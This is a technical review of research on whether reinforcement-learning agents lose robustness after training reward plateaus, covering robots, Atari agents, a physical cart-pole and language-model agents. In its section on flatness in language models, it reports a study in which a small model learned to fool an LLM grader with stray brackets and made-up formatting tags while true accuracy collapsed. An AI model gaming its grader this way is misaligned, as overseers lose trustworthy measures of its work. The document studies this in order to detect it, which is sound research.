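Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, propose a cheaper way to narrow the spread. PPO's critic normally predicts one number, the expected return. They replaced it with a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and penalised predictions with heavy tails:

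$$\hat A_t\leftarrow \hat A_t-w\,\mathrm{Kurt}\big(Z(s_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, $Z(s_t)$ is the predicted distribution, $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The penalty steers PPO away from situations where the critic predicts extreme results, and the method needs no extra episodes.

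They trained agents for 60 million steps with 10 seeds and measured the standard deviation of post-update returns:

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | With update rejection | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

On Walker2D the penalty reduced the spread by 75%, with comparable evaluation returns. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by more than half.

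This trains steadier agents but does not make the spread easier to measure. Estimating the spread from the critic would be a shortcut, but figures from Jabs and colleagues suggest that its accuracy would vary by robot. Across 10,000 alternative updates per robot, the correlation between the ordinary critic's values and the actual returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Ant and Hopper, and 0.20 on Walker2D. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation, so the critic would be least informative on Walker2D, which has by far the widest spread.

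### From flat weights to robust actions

A deployed robot's policy is no longer updated, so its left-tail probability matters only if policies that tolerate changed weights also tolerate changed conditions. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) argues that they do, at least when the changed condition is an error in the agent's actions.

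They assume that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed width. They also assume that the landscape is perfectly flat nearby, so that no weight change $\epsilon$ shorter than some length $\mathcal{E}$ affects the return. A small weight change shifts the mean action by

$$\delta=\mu_{\theta+\epsilon}(s)-\mu_\theta(s)\approx J(s)\,\epsilon,$$

where $J(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights. Shifting the mean by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding $\delta$ to every action the policy draws. Since the weight change costs no return, the action error costs none either. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy tolerates action errors up to a size of about $\lVert J\rVert\,\mathcal{E}$, where $\lVert J\rVert$ is the most that $J$ can stretch a weight change.

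That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because the argument covers only the action errors that a small weight change could have produced. Suppose weight changes of length 0.01 can move a walker's hip torque by up to 0.1 but its knee torque by only 0.001. The formula uses the larger figure and gives a tolerance of 0.1, yet the robot could still fall after a knee error of 0.05. A single weight change also shifts the actions in all states in a linked way, whereas a real disturbance can push one way at one step and the other way at the next. The argument gives good reason to expect a connection but doesn't guarantee one. Lee and Yoon acknowledge that nothing guarantees a limit on $\lVert J\rVert$ in a deep network, and they extend the idea to changed physics and rewards only informally.

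Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained agents with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a method that looks for flat ground. At each update, it first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts performance most. It then calculates there how to improve, and applies that correction to the original weights. They compared this version of PPO with the ordinary one over five seeds, after training both without disturbances. The table gives returns without noise and with random action noise of standard deviation 0.2:

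| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Retention | Flatness-seeking PPO | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 0.31 | 6,523 → 4,949 | 0.76 |
| Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 0.46 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 0.61 |
| Walker2D | 4,883 → 607 | 0.12 | 5,129 → 2,033 | 0.40 |

With a torso 20% heavier than in training, the ordinary Walker2D agents' return fell from 4,957 to 782, while the flatness-seeking agents lost nothing.

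The flatness-seeking agents also had higher nominal returns on all three robots, so they may just have learned better gaits. Two simpler tasks avoid this problem. On cart-pole, both versions scored the maximum of 500 without noise, and noise in the policy's action preferences lowered the scores to 464 for ordinary PPO and 481 for the flatness-seeking version. On a lunar-landing task, both scored 200 without noise, and noise lowered the scores to 175 and 188. Agents with equal returns therefore differed in robustness, though the differences were small and reported without error bars.

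Lee and Yoon report similar benefits for TRPO, an older relative of PPO. However, their TRPO results under changed mass and friction match the PPO results to the last digit for ordinary training, and almost exactly for flatness-seeking training. This is almost certainly a copying error, so those results don't count as a second test.

They also measured flatness directly, using the curvature of the landscape in its most curved direction. On HalfCheetah it was 15,193 for ordinary PPO and 276 for the flatness-seeking version, and on Hopper it was 131 and 81. The flatter policy was more robust within each task, but curvature was a poor guide to robustness across tasks. The ordinary Hopper policy (131) was flatter than the flatness-seeking HalfCheetah policy (276) but kept much less of its return under noise.

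Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids the differences between tasks, but weights often grow during training. A nudge of fixed length then becomes relatively smaller, which alone may make a later checkpoint look flatter. Scaling the nudge to the size of the weights helps. Left-tail probability doesn't need this correction because real updates set the size of the nudge. However, many runs lower the learning rate over time, and smaller updates will do less damage to any policy, so the tester should use the same learning rate for every checkpoint.

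All of Lee and Yoon's comparisons are between final policies from different training methods, so they can't show a decline within one run.

### Flatness in language models

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) extends Lee and Yoon's argument by allowing the reward to fall slightly near the optimum instead of requiring perfect flatness. It deals with reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation in which the model exploits errors in the scoring. If the true quality of an answer changes smoothly between similar answers, a narrow spike in the measured reward is probably a scoring error. A policy in a flat region of the reward is therefore less likely to be exploiting such an error.

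This suggests measuring the *gradient norm*, the length of the vector that training uses to update the weights. Training already computes that vector at every update, so the measurement takes almost no extra computation. In one run, a language model with a billion weights was trained to summarise online posts. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which was periodically replaced with the current model. After each replacement, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly, then levelled off. The gradient norm fell substantially only after the reward had levelled off. The language model's sensitivity to random weight changes and the reward model's error on the language model's answers fell along with it.

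These measurements were taken over time while reward was flat, and they show the opposite trend to hidden decline. For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues recommend continuing to train after reward stagnates. However, they measured sensitivity to changed weights, not performance on changed tasks.

In another experiment, a small model solved school maths problems while a second language model graded its answers. Without any safeguard, the small model learned to confuse the grader with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The grader's scores climbed while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. A rising norm is therefore a plausible warning sign of over-optimisation. A falling norm is harder to interpret. It may mean that the policy has reached a flatter region of the reward landscape, but the norm also falls when a model gets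 every attempt right and the advantages become zero. Ackermann and colleagues add that a policy could settle on a maximum that is flat but wrong, in which case the norm would be misleading.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added sharpness-aware minimisation to GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, a small Qwen model trained this way solved 15.2% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 15.6% after ordinary GRPO. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.3% at least once, compared with 64.8%. The training loss was also much flatter around its weights, rising by 0.06 instead of 0.44 when random noise was added to them. With three seeds, the 95% intervals for the 256-attempt scores overlap, though the average rose for all three algorithms tested on each of two models. These scores measure the variety of a model's answers, not whether it would cope with reworded or disrupted problems.

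### Falling entropy as a warning

Training software usually records policy entropy already, and there is a theoretical reason to monitor it. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2022), Eysenbach and Levine proved that training an agent with an entropy bonus also trains it for certain worst-case changes in its reward. They proved a similar but weaker result for changes in the dynamics, which requires modifying the reward used in training.

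The case of a single decision between $n$ actions shows what kind of protection this is. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ and $r(a)$ its reward, and let an opponent cut each reward by an amount $c(a)$, where a negative cut is a rise. The opponent has a budget: the average of $e^{c(a)}$ over all actions can't exceed 1, so a large cut to one action requires a rise elsewhere. The agent's worst-case average reward is then exactly

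$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)+H(p)-\ln n,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. Take two routes that each pay 1. An agent that uses each half the time has an entropy of $\ln 2$, so its worst case is still 1. An agent that takes the first route 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06, and the opponent can reduce its average to 0.36 by making that route worse and the other one better.

The entropy bonus protects against changes that penalize predictable actions. In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, simulated robot arms trained with the bonus also performed better after changes such as a new obstacle. But their proof covers training for high entropy, and doesn't show that robustness falls when entropy falls between two checkpoints of an ordinary run.

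The cyber-security agent's entropy shrank before its return collapsed. *Unveiling the Black Box* tracks the entropy of agents learning to break into simulated computer networks, along with other internal signals such as errors in their value estimates and which stored experiences they reuse most. It claims that these signals change well before overall performance drops. Reward is an especially poor guide in this setting because an agent can inflate it by repeating low-value connections that don't advance the attack. The case is some evidence that entropy can give early warning of a visible collapse, but not that it can reveal a loss of robustness while return stays flat.

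An alarm also has to avoid false positives. If 5 of 100 runs eventually collapse, and entropy drops sharply in all 5 but also in 40 of the healthy runs, then only 5 of the 45 alarms (11%) are correct. False alarms are likely to be common because entropy normally falls as agents, including language models, learn.

High entropy doesn't necessarily mean the agent is robust either. The agent may choose randomly between actions that make no difference, like the early paddle movements in Pong, and still have no useful alternative when a route is blocked.

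How useful entropy is also depends on the algorithm. A TD3 policy outputs a single action, so it has no entropy to monitor. SAC is often set up to hold average entropy near a target, and the average would then stay flat even if the agent became nearly deterministic in a few important states. It helps to measure entropy on the same states at every checkpoint, since the average can otherwise change just because the agent visits different ones.

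### Counting the states where a decision holds

One can also measure how far a state has to change before the policy picks a different action. *STACHE* (2025) does this for environments whose states consist of discrete features. Starting from one state, it changes one feature at a time, keeps each new state in which the policy still picks the same action, and searches outwards from there. The connected set of states it finds is the decision's *robustness region*. The method also looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.

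Suppose a taxi on a grid decides to drive north. At an early checkpoint, it would make the same decision from 12 connected squares, but at a later one it would do so from only 3. A smaller error in its estimated position would now change what it does.

Whether a small region is bad depends on the square. Next to a passenger, a small region is correct because the taxi should act differently one step away. A taxi that always drives north has the largest possible region and is useless. The count therefore shows where decisions have become sensitive, but the tester still has to run episodes to learn how much a flipped decision hurts performance. The search also becomes impractical when there are many features, and for Walker2D the tester would first have to divide 17 continuous numbers into steps.

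### Which signals are worth the cost?

The table lists the signals from cheapest to most expensive.

| Signal | Cost per checkpoint | Evidence that it predicts measured robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Almost none, as training computes it | Weak: followed weight sensitivity and reward errors in language models |
| Policy entropy | Almost none | Moderate for training with an entropy bonus, weak for a fall within a run |
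| Robustness region | Many queries to the policy, but no episodes | Weak: shows where decisions flip, but not the loss of return |
| Flatness under weight nudges | Typically dozens to hundreds of episodes | Strongest: flatter policies kept more return under noise and changed physics |
| Left-tail probability | About 1,000 updates and 1,000 episodes | Plausible: failures come from sudden missteps, but without a test under changed conditions |

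Flatness has the strongest evidence because Lee and Yoon measured both flatness and robustness for the same training methods. Entropy is second, supported mostly by results on training with an entropy bonus. Left-tail probability is third. It reveals fragile gaits that the mean return hides, but its link to robustness against noise, pushes or changed gravity is still a conjecture. The gradient norm and the robustness region have the weakest evidence.

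The left-tail measurement, which takes the most compute of these signals, needs more episodes than the perturbation test it is meant to predict. With 1,000 updates, it takes twice as many episodes as a perturbation test with 100 episodes at each of five strengths, which takes 500. A tester who can simulate the change that matters should therefore do so directly. Entropy and gradient norm take little enough compute to record throughout a run, and a sudden shift in either is a reason to run the perturbation test early. The signals that take more compute are most useful when nobody knows which change to simulate.

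## Does robustness decline after reward saturates in control and game agents?

Some agents seem to lose robustness after reward saturates, but none of the experiments below proves it. Researchers have followed walking robots, a physical cart-pole and video-game agents over time, but they usually didn't test whether nominal return stayed flat. In some experiments return was still rising as robustness fell, and in others return fell too. Sometimes longer training did no harm.

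### Walkers that speed up and fall sooner

The marathon walkers are the most thoroughly measured example. Gábrisch and Megyeri trained ten agents for each combination of robot and algorithm. They used TRPO on Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, and on Hopper they also used SPPO, a smoothed version of PPO, with and without training against attacks. The table gives the median distance before a fall for each run's final checkpoint and for whichever of its 20 checkpoints went furthest. The last column comes from separate runs with a different limit on episode length.

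| Robot and algorithm | Final checkpoint | Furthest checkpoint | Final checkpoint, changed episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 2,861 | 3,207 | 13,370 |
| Walker2D, TRPO | 6,856 | 7,823 | 25,484 |
| Humanoid, TRPO | 14,212 | 14,212 | 37,905 |
| Hopper, SPPO | 2,567 | 5,630 | 2,093 |
| Hopper, SPPO with attacks | 3,021 | 4,396 | 3,298 |

Distance here is speed multiplied by the number of steps. If the speed is in metres per second, Walker2D's 6,856 is about 55 metres.

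With TRPO, the final checkpoints fell 11% short of the best distance on Hopper and 12% short on Walker2D, and matched it on Humanoid. Gaps this small could easily be luck, because each TRPO checkpoint had only 10 test episodes. If a walker is equally likely to fall at every step, the standard deviation of its distance is about as large as the mean, so an average over 10 episodes has a standard error of about 32% of the mean. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then look about 60% better than it really is.

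The loss is larger when measured by how long the robots stayed up. Dividing median distance by median speed gives roughly 1,330 steps for the final Walker2D checkpoints and 1,860 for the ones that lasted longest, though luck inflates this difference too. The longer-lasting robots moved at half the speed. If each step earns 1 point plus the speed, they earned about 3.6 points per step, compared with 6.2 for the final checkpoints. Nominal return was therefore almost certainly higher at the end of training, which means robustness fell while return was still rising.

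The SPPO results on Hopper look different. The final checkpoints lasted about 980 steps out of a maximum of 2,000, while the checkpoints that travelled furthest lasted about 1,990. Luck can't explain this gap, because with 100 test episodes per checkpoint the standard error is at most 100 steps. The final checkpoints were also slower (2.62 compared with 2.83), so they hadn't traded stability for speed.

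Their ordinary score must have dropped as well. An average of 980 steps means that some falls happened within the 1,000 steps of a normal training episode. The final checkpoints' nominal return was therefore at most about

$$980\times3.62\approx3550,$$

while the furthest-going checkpoints, which lost only 10 of their 2,000 steps on average, earned at least

$$990\times3.83\approx3790.$$

These figures are rough because they combine medians from ten runs, and Gábrisch and Megyeri don't report the returns themselves. They still suggest a mild collapse that a careful plot of average return would have shown.

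The runs with a changed episode limit support this distinction. In the TRPO runs, the limit started at 125 steps and doubled whenever two thirds of the episodes in a batch reached it, up to 4,000. Total training stayed roughly the same. Final distances at least doubled on all three robots and more than tripled on Hopper and Walker2D. This would be expected if the original walkers had become more prone to falling after step 1,000, when falls did not reduce their reward. Longer episodes did not consistently help with SPPO, where many of the falls already happened within normal episodes.

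Gábrisch and Megyeri advise choosing a checkpoint by its speed, distance or time before a fall, depending on what matters to the user, rather than automatically taking the last one.

### Disturbing the walker during training

Robustness can fall after step 1,000 in an otherwise unchanged environment. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) tracked a PPO agent's training return on Walker2D alongside a test score, the area under its curve of return against disturbance strength. Both measures improved at first, but with further training the agent overfitted and its test score fell.

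That experiment is close to the one needed to detect hidden decline, but the one-sentence description of the plot omits the size of the drop, the disturbance that caused it, and whether training return had already levelled off. The result could be hidden decline, or the changes that added the last few hundred points of return could also have made the agent less robust.

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO, such as one with smaller networks and one with an entropy bonus. For each combination of five simulated tasks and four kinds of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between the variants' training returns and their scores under disturbance. The correlation was negative in 18 of the 20 cases and reached −0.95 on HalfCheetah with observation noise. But with only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and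 only three of the 20 were. Differences between variants also don't show what happens to any one agent as it trains.

### Game agents in unfamiliar traffic

The clearest fall in a held-out score comes from the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road as many times as it can before time runs out. The game has several built-in modes with different traffic. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained agents on the default mode for 50 million frames with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Every 500,000 frames, they saved a checkpoint and ran it for 100 episodes in each of three versions the agent had not trained on. They repeated this with five random seeds.

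In the two versions with buses and heavier, faster traffic, the average score rose early in training and later fell. In a version where some cars change speed, it rose and then levelled off. The table shows the scores after 50 million frames. It also includes agents trained with regularisation (penalising large weights and randomly switching off neurons) and a program that always repeats the single best action, presumably "up".

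| Version of Freeway | Ordinary DQN | Regularised DQN | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (training) | 31.4 | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| Heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Heavier traffic, collisions send the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

In heavy traffic, the fully trained agent did far worse than a program that ignores the traffic. The rise and fall may therefore have happened because the agent first learned to keep moving up, which works a little in any traffic, and then replaced this with a way of dodging cars that works only in the default traffic. If so, it lost a crude habit that happened to transfer rather than a skill at handling heavy traffic.

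Whether this fall counts as hidden decline depends on when it happened. The default score rose from 3.0 after 10 million frames to 31.4 after 50 million and 32.1 after 100 million, so it was nearly flat from 50 million onwards, but the tests in other versions stopped at 50 million. Some of the fall may have come after the default score levelled off, but Farebrother and colleagues don't separate that part from the rest or say how small a change counts as a plateau.

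The other three games showed no such clear rise and fall. Hero and Space Invaders provide little evidence about plateaus because the agents were still learning the default mode. Between 50 and 100 million frames, the default score rose from 9,034 to 13,961 in Hero and from 699 to 927 in Space Invaders. In Breakout it barely changed (72.5 to 73.4), but there too the tests in the other mode ended at 50 million frames.

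A few of the maze agents trained by Zhang and colleagues got worse on new mazes. This is better evidence that hidden decline can happen, because return in the training mazes had a maximum that the best agents reached.

The held-out score in these experiments rose before it fell. This matters because an agent can also do well in training without ever having been able to generalise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, gives an example. In most games, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became good at the first several, but tests on randomly chosen sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing that transferred. A test at the end of training can't distinguish such an agent from one that used to generalise and stopped.

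DQN's use of *temporal-difference learning* may be one cause of the decline in Freeway. This method adjusts the estimated value of a state towards the reward that follows plus the estimated value of the next state. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks trained this way on tasks with frequent rewards generalised less between states than either networks with random weights or networks trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO.

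Lyle and colleagues then trained new networks to imitate the finished agents. This improved results on new Procgen levels and made the agents more robust to changes in their input. So a finished agent's behaviour may be more general than its network, and imitation can recover some of what was lost in training. But the experiment doesn't show that this loss grows during a plateau, and it wouldn't explain the drop in the PPO walker.

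### A cart-pole controller that gets worse

The controllers in *NFQ2.0* got worse in all five runs, but this decline is visible in the ordinary score. Each run used a physical cart-pole built from standard industrial parts and lasted 500 episodes of up to 400 steps (20 seconds). After every training episode, the researchers tested the current policy once without random actions and measured its average cost per step, where lower is better.

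The policies with the lowest costs appeared after 74 to 108 episodes. From about episode 100 to 200, the vast majority of policies swung the pole up and kept it within 10 degrees of vertical. After that, most policies regularly let the pole leave this range, dropped it, or let the cart wander from the centre of the track. The rise in cost is clear on a logarithmic scale, but someone judging the plateau by eye on a linear scale might well miss it because the costs of the first episodes are so large.

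Part of the apparent decline came from the test itself. Each test started from wherever the cart and pole happened to be. As the stored data grew, updates took longer, so the pole had more time to stop swinging and the next swing-up was harder. This gradually raised costs between episodes 120 and 200. By about episode 200, the pole was always hanging almost still at the start, so this effect can't explain why the policies kept getting worse after that. The researchers also traced a few later cost spikes to starts near the end of the track. In extra tests from random positions, the policies behind those spikes did about as well as the ones before and after them.

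The policy saved after episode 105 of one run is the best example of how a single test can mislead. It looked fine in its 20-second evaluation, so the researchers included it among five policies for longer testing and gave each policy five trials of up to four minutes. In several trials, it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. The policies from episodes 134, 160 and 206 kept the pole up in every trial.

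This reflects too little testing rather than a hidden decline, because the unreliable policy came before the reliable ones. The candidates also became steadier with training. Once the pole was up, its average deviation from vertical was 1.68 degrees for the policy from episode 74, which had the lowest cost in the original tests, and between 1.23 and 1.27 degrees for the three latest. These policies aren't typical of late training, because the researchers had picked them for their good scores. Still, choosing the policy with the lowest recorded cost would have missed the best ones.

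A further experiment gives some idea of the cause. The researchers trained three new networks using only the recorded data from the first 134 episodes. The networks performed well after 64 to 80 updates and for a while afterward, but two of them got visibly worse within 400 updates, even though the learning rate was a tenth of the original. Continued training on the same data can therefore be enough to damage a controller, even if its experience hasn't narrowed. A policy trained from scratch on all 500 episodes balanced the pole at least as steadily as any other (1.19 degrees), so the later data wasn't bad either.

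These five runs make *NFQ2.0* fairly strong evidence of visible collapse. But the tests differed from training only in the starting position, so they can't show how the controllers' ability to handle a push or a heavier pole changed.

### Does training past 200,000 steps hurt?

A recent paper makes a more specific claim about overtraining. In the 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition, agents looked for a target in a simulated landscape using low-resolution greyscale images. One track scored them on normal images and on images changed by fog, different lighting and similar effects. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe their winning entries, which they trained with PPO. These are the success rates they report for different networks:

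| Network | Normal images (%) | Changed images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-layer residual network | 81.0 | 51.0 | 30.0 |
| 4-layer residual network | 91.4 | 84.0 | 7.4 |
| The same, trained on altered images | 72.6 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Two-layer network | 94.2 | 89.0 | 5.2 |
| Two-layer network with gating | 95.6 | 88.0 | 7.6 |
| The same, with normalised inputs | 96.8 | 94.0 | 2.8 |

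Pham and colleagues conclude that simple networks are more robust because they have less capacity to memorise details of the training images. That may be right, but the table also shows that networks with higher normal success nearly always had higher success on changed images. Normal success was therefore a good guide to robustness here, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of PPO variants.

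Pham and colleagues also write that results were best after around 200,000 training steps and that further training can harm generalisation. The checkpoints they cite for this come from the competition's other track, which measured *neural alignment*. This is how well activity in the agent's network predicts recordings from more than 19,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice doing the same task. Neural alignment could easily fall without the agent getting worse at finding its target in fog.

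Even for neural alignment, the data don't support the claim. Here are the nine checkpoints with the same large network:

| Training steps | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.1467 |
| 80,000 | 0.1495 |
| 200,000 | 0.1507 |
| 200,000 | 0.1470 |
| 220,000 | 0.1497 |
| 320,000 | 0.1496 |
| 375,000 | 0.1470 |
| 520,000 | 0.1470 |
| 1,140,000 | 0.1517 |

The model with the most training has the highest score. The two models with 200,000 steps can't both come from the same run, and their scores differ by 0.0037, about three quarters of the range across all nine models. Most of the variation could therefore come from differences between runs. The correlation between steps and score is 0.44 across the nine models and −0.24 without the longest-trained one, but with so few points, neither is distinguishable from zero. A separate two-layer network from the robustness track scored 0.1451, which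 keeps the range for all ten models below 0.007.

The few behavioural results they report also show no sign of harm. Most of these checkpoints had a combined success score of 89% to 91%, averaged over normal and changed images. The most robust agent in the competition trained for much longer than 200,000 steps, with 1.4 million for its basic network and another 350,000 after the researchers added gating. They don't report how its success on changed images developed during training. So the competition results show that architecture can greatly affect robustness, but they provide no evidence that the extra training reduced it.

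### When longer training keeps or improves robustness

Many of the maze agents got no worse with longer training. The regularised Freeway agents' scores in unfamiliar versions of the game rose through most of the run.

However, the regularised agents learned more slowly. Their default score was 25.9 after 50 million frames and 29.0 after 100 million, still below what the ordinary agents had reached by 50 million, so they may not have reached the stage at which the ordinary agents declined. In heavy traffic, they scored about as well as the program that repeats one action, so the benefit there may only be that they kept the habit of moving up. The version with changing speeds is better evidence for regularisation, because they scored 20.6 there, well above both the ordinary agents and the one-action program.

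Training on varied conditions should help agents stay robust. Zhao and colleagues trained Walker2D agents with and without random noise in their actions. Without noise at test time, the two groups earned nearly the same return (3,597 and 3,679). With noise, the noise-trained agents kept 85% of their return and the others kept 57%. Agents with similar nominal returns can therefore differ widely in robustness, as did the policies that reacted differently to a single update. But agents trained with randomly altered physics did no better under altered physics than agents trained normally.

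Variety can also come from replacing tasks the agent has finished learning. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to race through gates, using many tracks at once. When the reward on one track stopped changing, their system was likely to replace it with a new track, making about 3,000 swaps during training. They scored the agent on unseen tracks by success rate divided by lap time. These swaps raised the best score by about 10% compared with keeping the original tracks, while swapping at random times lowered it by 3%.

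Green and colleagues justify swapping by saying that an agent begins to overfit to a track once its reward has saturated. Their agents trained on a single track fit that description. They completed none of the unseen tracks, and adding a gate along the path an agent already flew made it crash. With the full method, an agent completed 69.8% of unseen tracks. On four courses designed by people, also unseen, it was only about 15% slower than specialists trained on each one. The 10% gain isn't evidence of a decline, though, because it compares the *highest* scores from each kind of run, which a later fall on the original tracks wouldn't affect. Further training on finished tracks may have wasted time without harming the agent.

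*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours the wasted-time explanation for a similar result. Its method trains a simulated two-legged robot on varied terrain and stops training on each terrain once the reward there is high enough. Without this rule, the final agents were substantially worse in tests of robustness and generalisation. The paper's explanation is that they spent much of their training on terrain they had already mastered and so reached fewer difficult terrains. These results come from final agents, with five runs per setting, so they can't show whether any agent was more robust earlier in training.

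Continued training can also target robustness directly. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) first trained simulated robots with PPO and the original reward. They then trained several copies of the agent, each with a slightly different reward, and scored them all by the original reward in environments with different physics. The best copy became the starting point for the next round. After many rounds, the agents did about as well in unseen environments as in training, whereas ordinary PPO agents did much worse. The extra training seems to have helped because it kept only copies that coped with changed physics, which ordinary training doesn't do.

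### How the studies compare

Game agents tested on unfamiliar levels or modes are the best candidates for a hidden decline in robustness, followed by the PPO walker tested under disturbances. None of the studies that followed agents over time clearly shows robustness improving while return stays flat, though the steadier cart-pole policies from late in training come close. The table leaves out the terrain and reward-shaping studies, which compare the final agents produced by different training methods.

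| Study | Closest pattern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, mazes | Hidden decline in a few agents, stable performance in many | Shows only the agents with the highest training reward |
| Farebrother and colleagues, Freeway | Hidden decline, or robustness falling while return rises | Tests stop at about the point where the default score is clearly flat |
| Zhao and colleagues, Walker2D | Hidden decline, or robustness falling while return rises | No size given for the drop and no test for a plateau |
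| Gábrisch and Megyeri, TRPO walkers | Robustness falls while return still rises | Only 10 test episodes per checkpoint |
| Gábrisch and Megyeri, SPPO on Hopper | Visible collapse | Nominal return has to be inferred from speed and distance |
| *NFQ2.0*, cart-pole | Visible collapse | No test under changed conditions, apart from starting position |
| Pham and colleagues, Mouse vs. AI | None | Checkpoint scores measure neural alignment, not robustness |
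| Green and colleagues, drone racing | None, but replacing finished tracks helps | Compares the highest scores, which would hide a later decline |

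## Do language-model agents lose robustness during long reinforcement learning?

Some language-model agents lose robustness during long reinforcement learning, but usually while training reward is still rising or after it has begun to fall. The closest match to a decline during a reward plateau is an agent that learned to repair machine-learning code. Late in the run, its training reward stayed stable while its score on unseen tasks fell. Many other experiments only compare a model before and after training, and their results differ on how much performance it loses outside its training domain.

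### Training on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. It often uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem.

In multi-turn agent training, the model issues a command or makes a move, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. It often receives a reward only at the end. A "training step" here means one update from a batch of such episodes, so 150 steps can represent thousands of attempts.

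### Falling scores on unseen repair tasks

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to find and fix bugs that another AI agent had planted in working machine-learning projects. The model worked from a command line. In most training stages, half of the reward depended on how much of the project's lost performance the model recovered. The other half was the share of bugs that a second language model judged to be fixed. Without the second half, fixing one major bug could bring the reward close to its maximum while other bugs remained.

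They compared three training regimes. Easy Only used projects with 1 to 5 planted edits, Hard Only used projects with 30 to 34, and All Difficulties moved from easy to hard in three stages. Each training step used 80 episodes. During training, they tested the model on held-out tasks of the same difficulty as those it was training on.

The held-out score eventually fell in all three regimes. In Easy Only, it declined during a 50-step extension past step 150. In All Difficulties, it declined after step 72 of the hard stage, and in Hard Only it fell sharply after step 400.

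Training reward was stable through the hard stage of All Difficulties, which makes this run a good candidate for hidden decline. Wu and colleagues call the late decline in the other two runs overfitting, which usually means that training reward did not fall. But they also describe Hard Only as ending in a "late collapse", so its training reward may have fallen too.

Overfitting is plausible. By step 72 of the hard stage, the All Difficulties agent had returned to each of its 40 training projects an average of about 79 times, making eight attempts each time. The projects stayed the same across stages, although the planted bugs changed.

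Luck may also explain some of the decline, as it did with the marathon walkers' best checkpoints. Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out score in each run, so the later scores are lower by definition, although luck is less likely to explain a sharp drop. They don't report the size of the declines in their account of the training dynamics, and they seem to have done only one run per regime.

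The hard stage also shows how a rule change can complicate a plateau. After 20 steps, the researchers cut the limit on each episode from 80 turns to 60. The share of episodes that hit the limit jumped from 42% to 81%, and reward dipped. Like the stability gap, the loss was temporary. The agent soon learned to finish faster, and by the end of the run only 19% of episodes hit the limit.

### Higher training reward with little gain on the test

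Extra training reward can also bring no improvement in test performance, even when no test score falls. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that kept only part of what the model learned.

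To do this, they split the total change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$, into a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors and $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of each pattern. Every 10 training steps, they discarded everything except the strongest pattern, then continued training from there.

With ordinary GRPO, training reward kept rising and ended well above that of the restricted version, but performance on test puzzles was only marginally better. Ye and colleagues call this *implicit reward overfitting*. It shows that a large part of a rise in training reward may not carry over to new problems. The experiment isn't evidence of a decline during a plateau, because reward was still rising and the comparison is between two training methods.

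In a separate test, Ye and colleagues removed all changes except the strongest pattern from finished models. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety benchmark and from 78.2 to 74.6 on following instructions. Changes that barely help on held-out puzzles can therefore still affect performance on other tasks.

### A format error that training never punished

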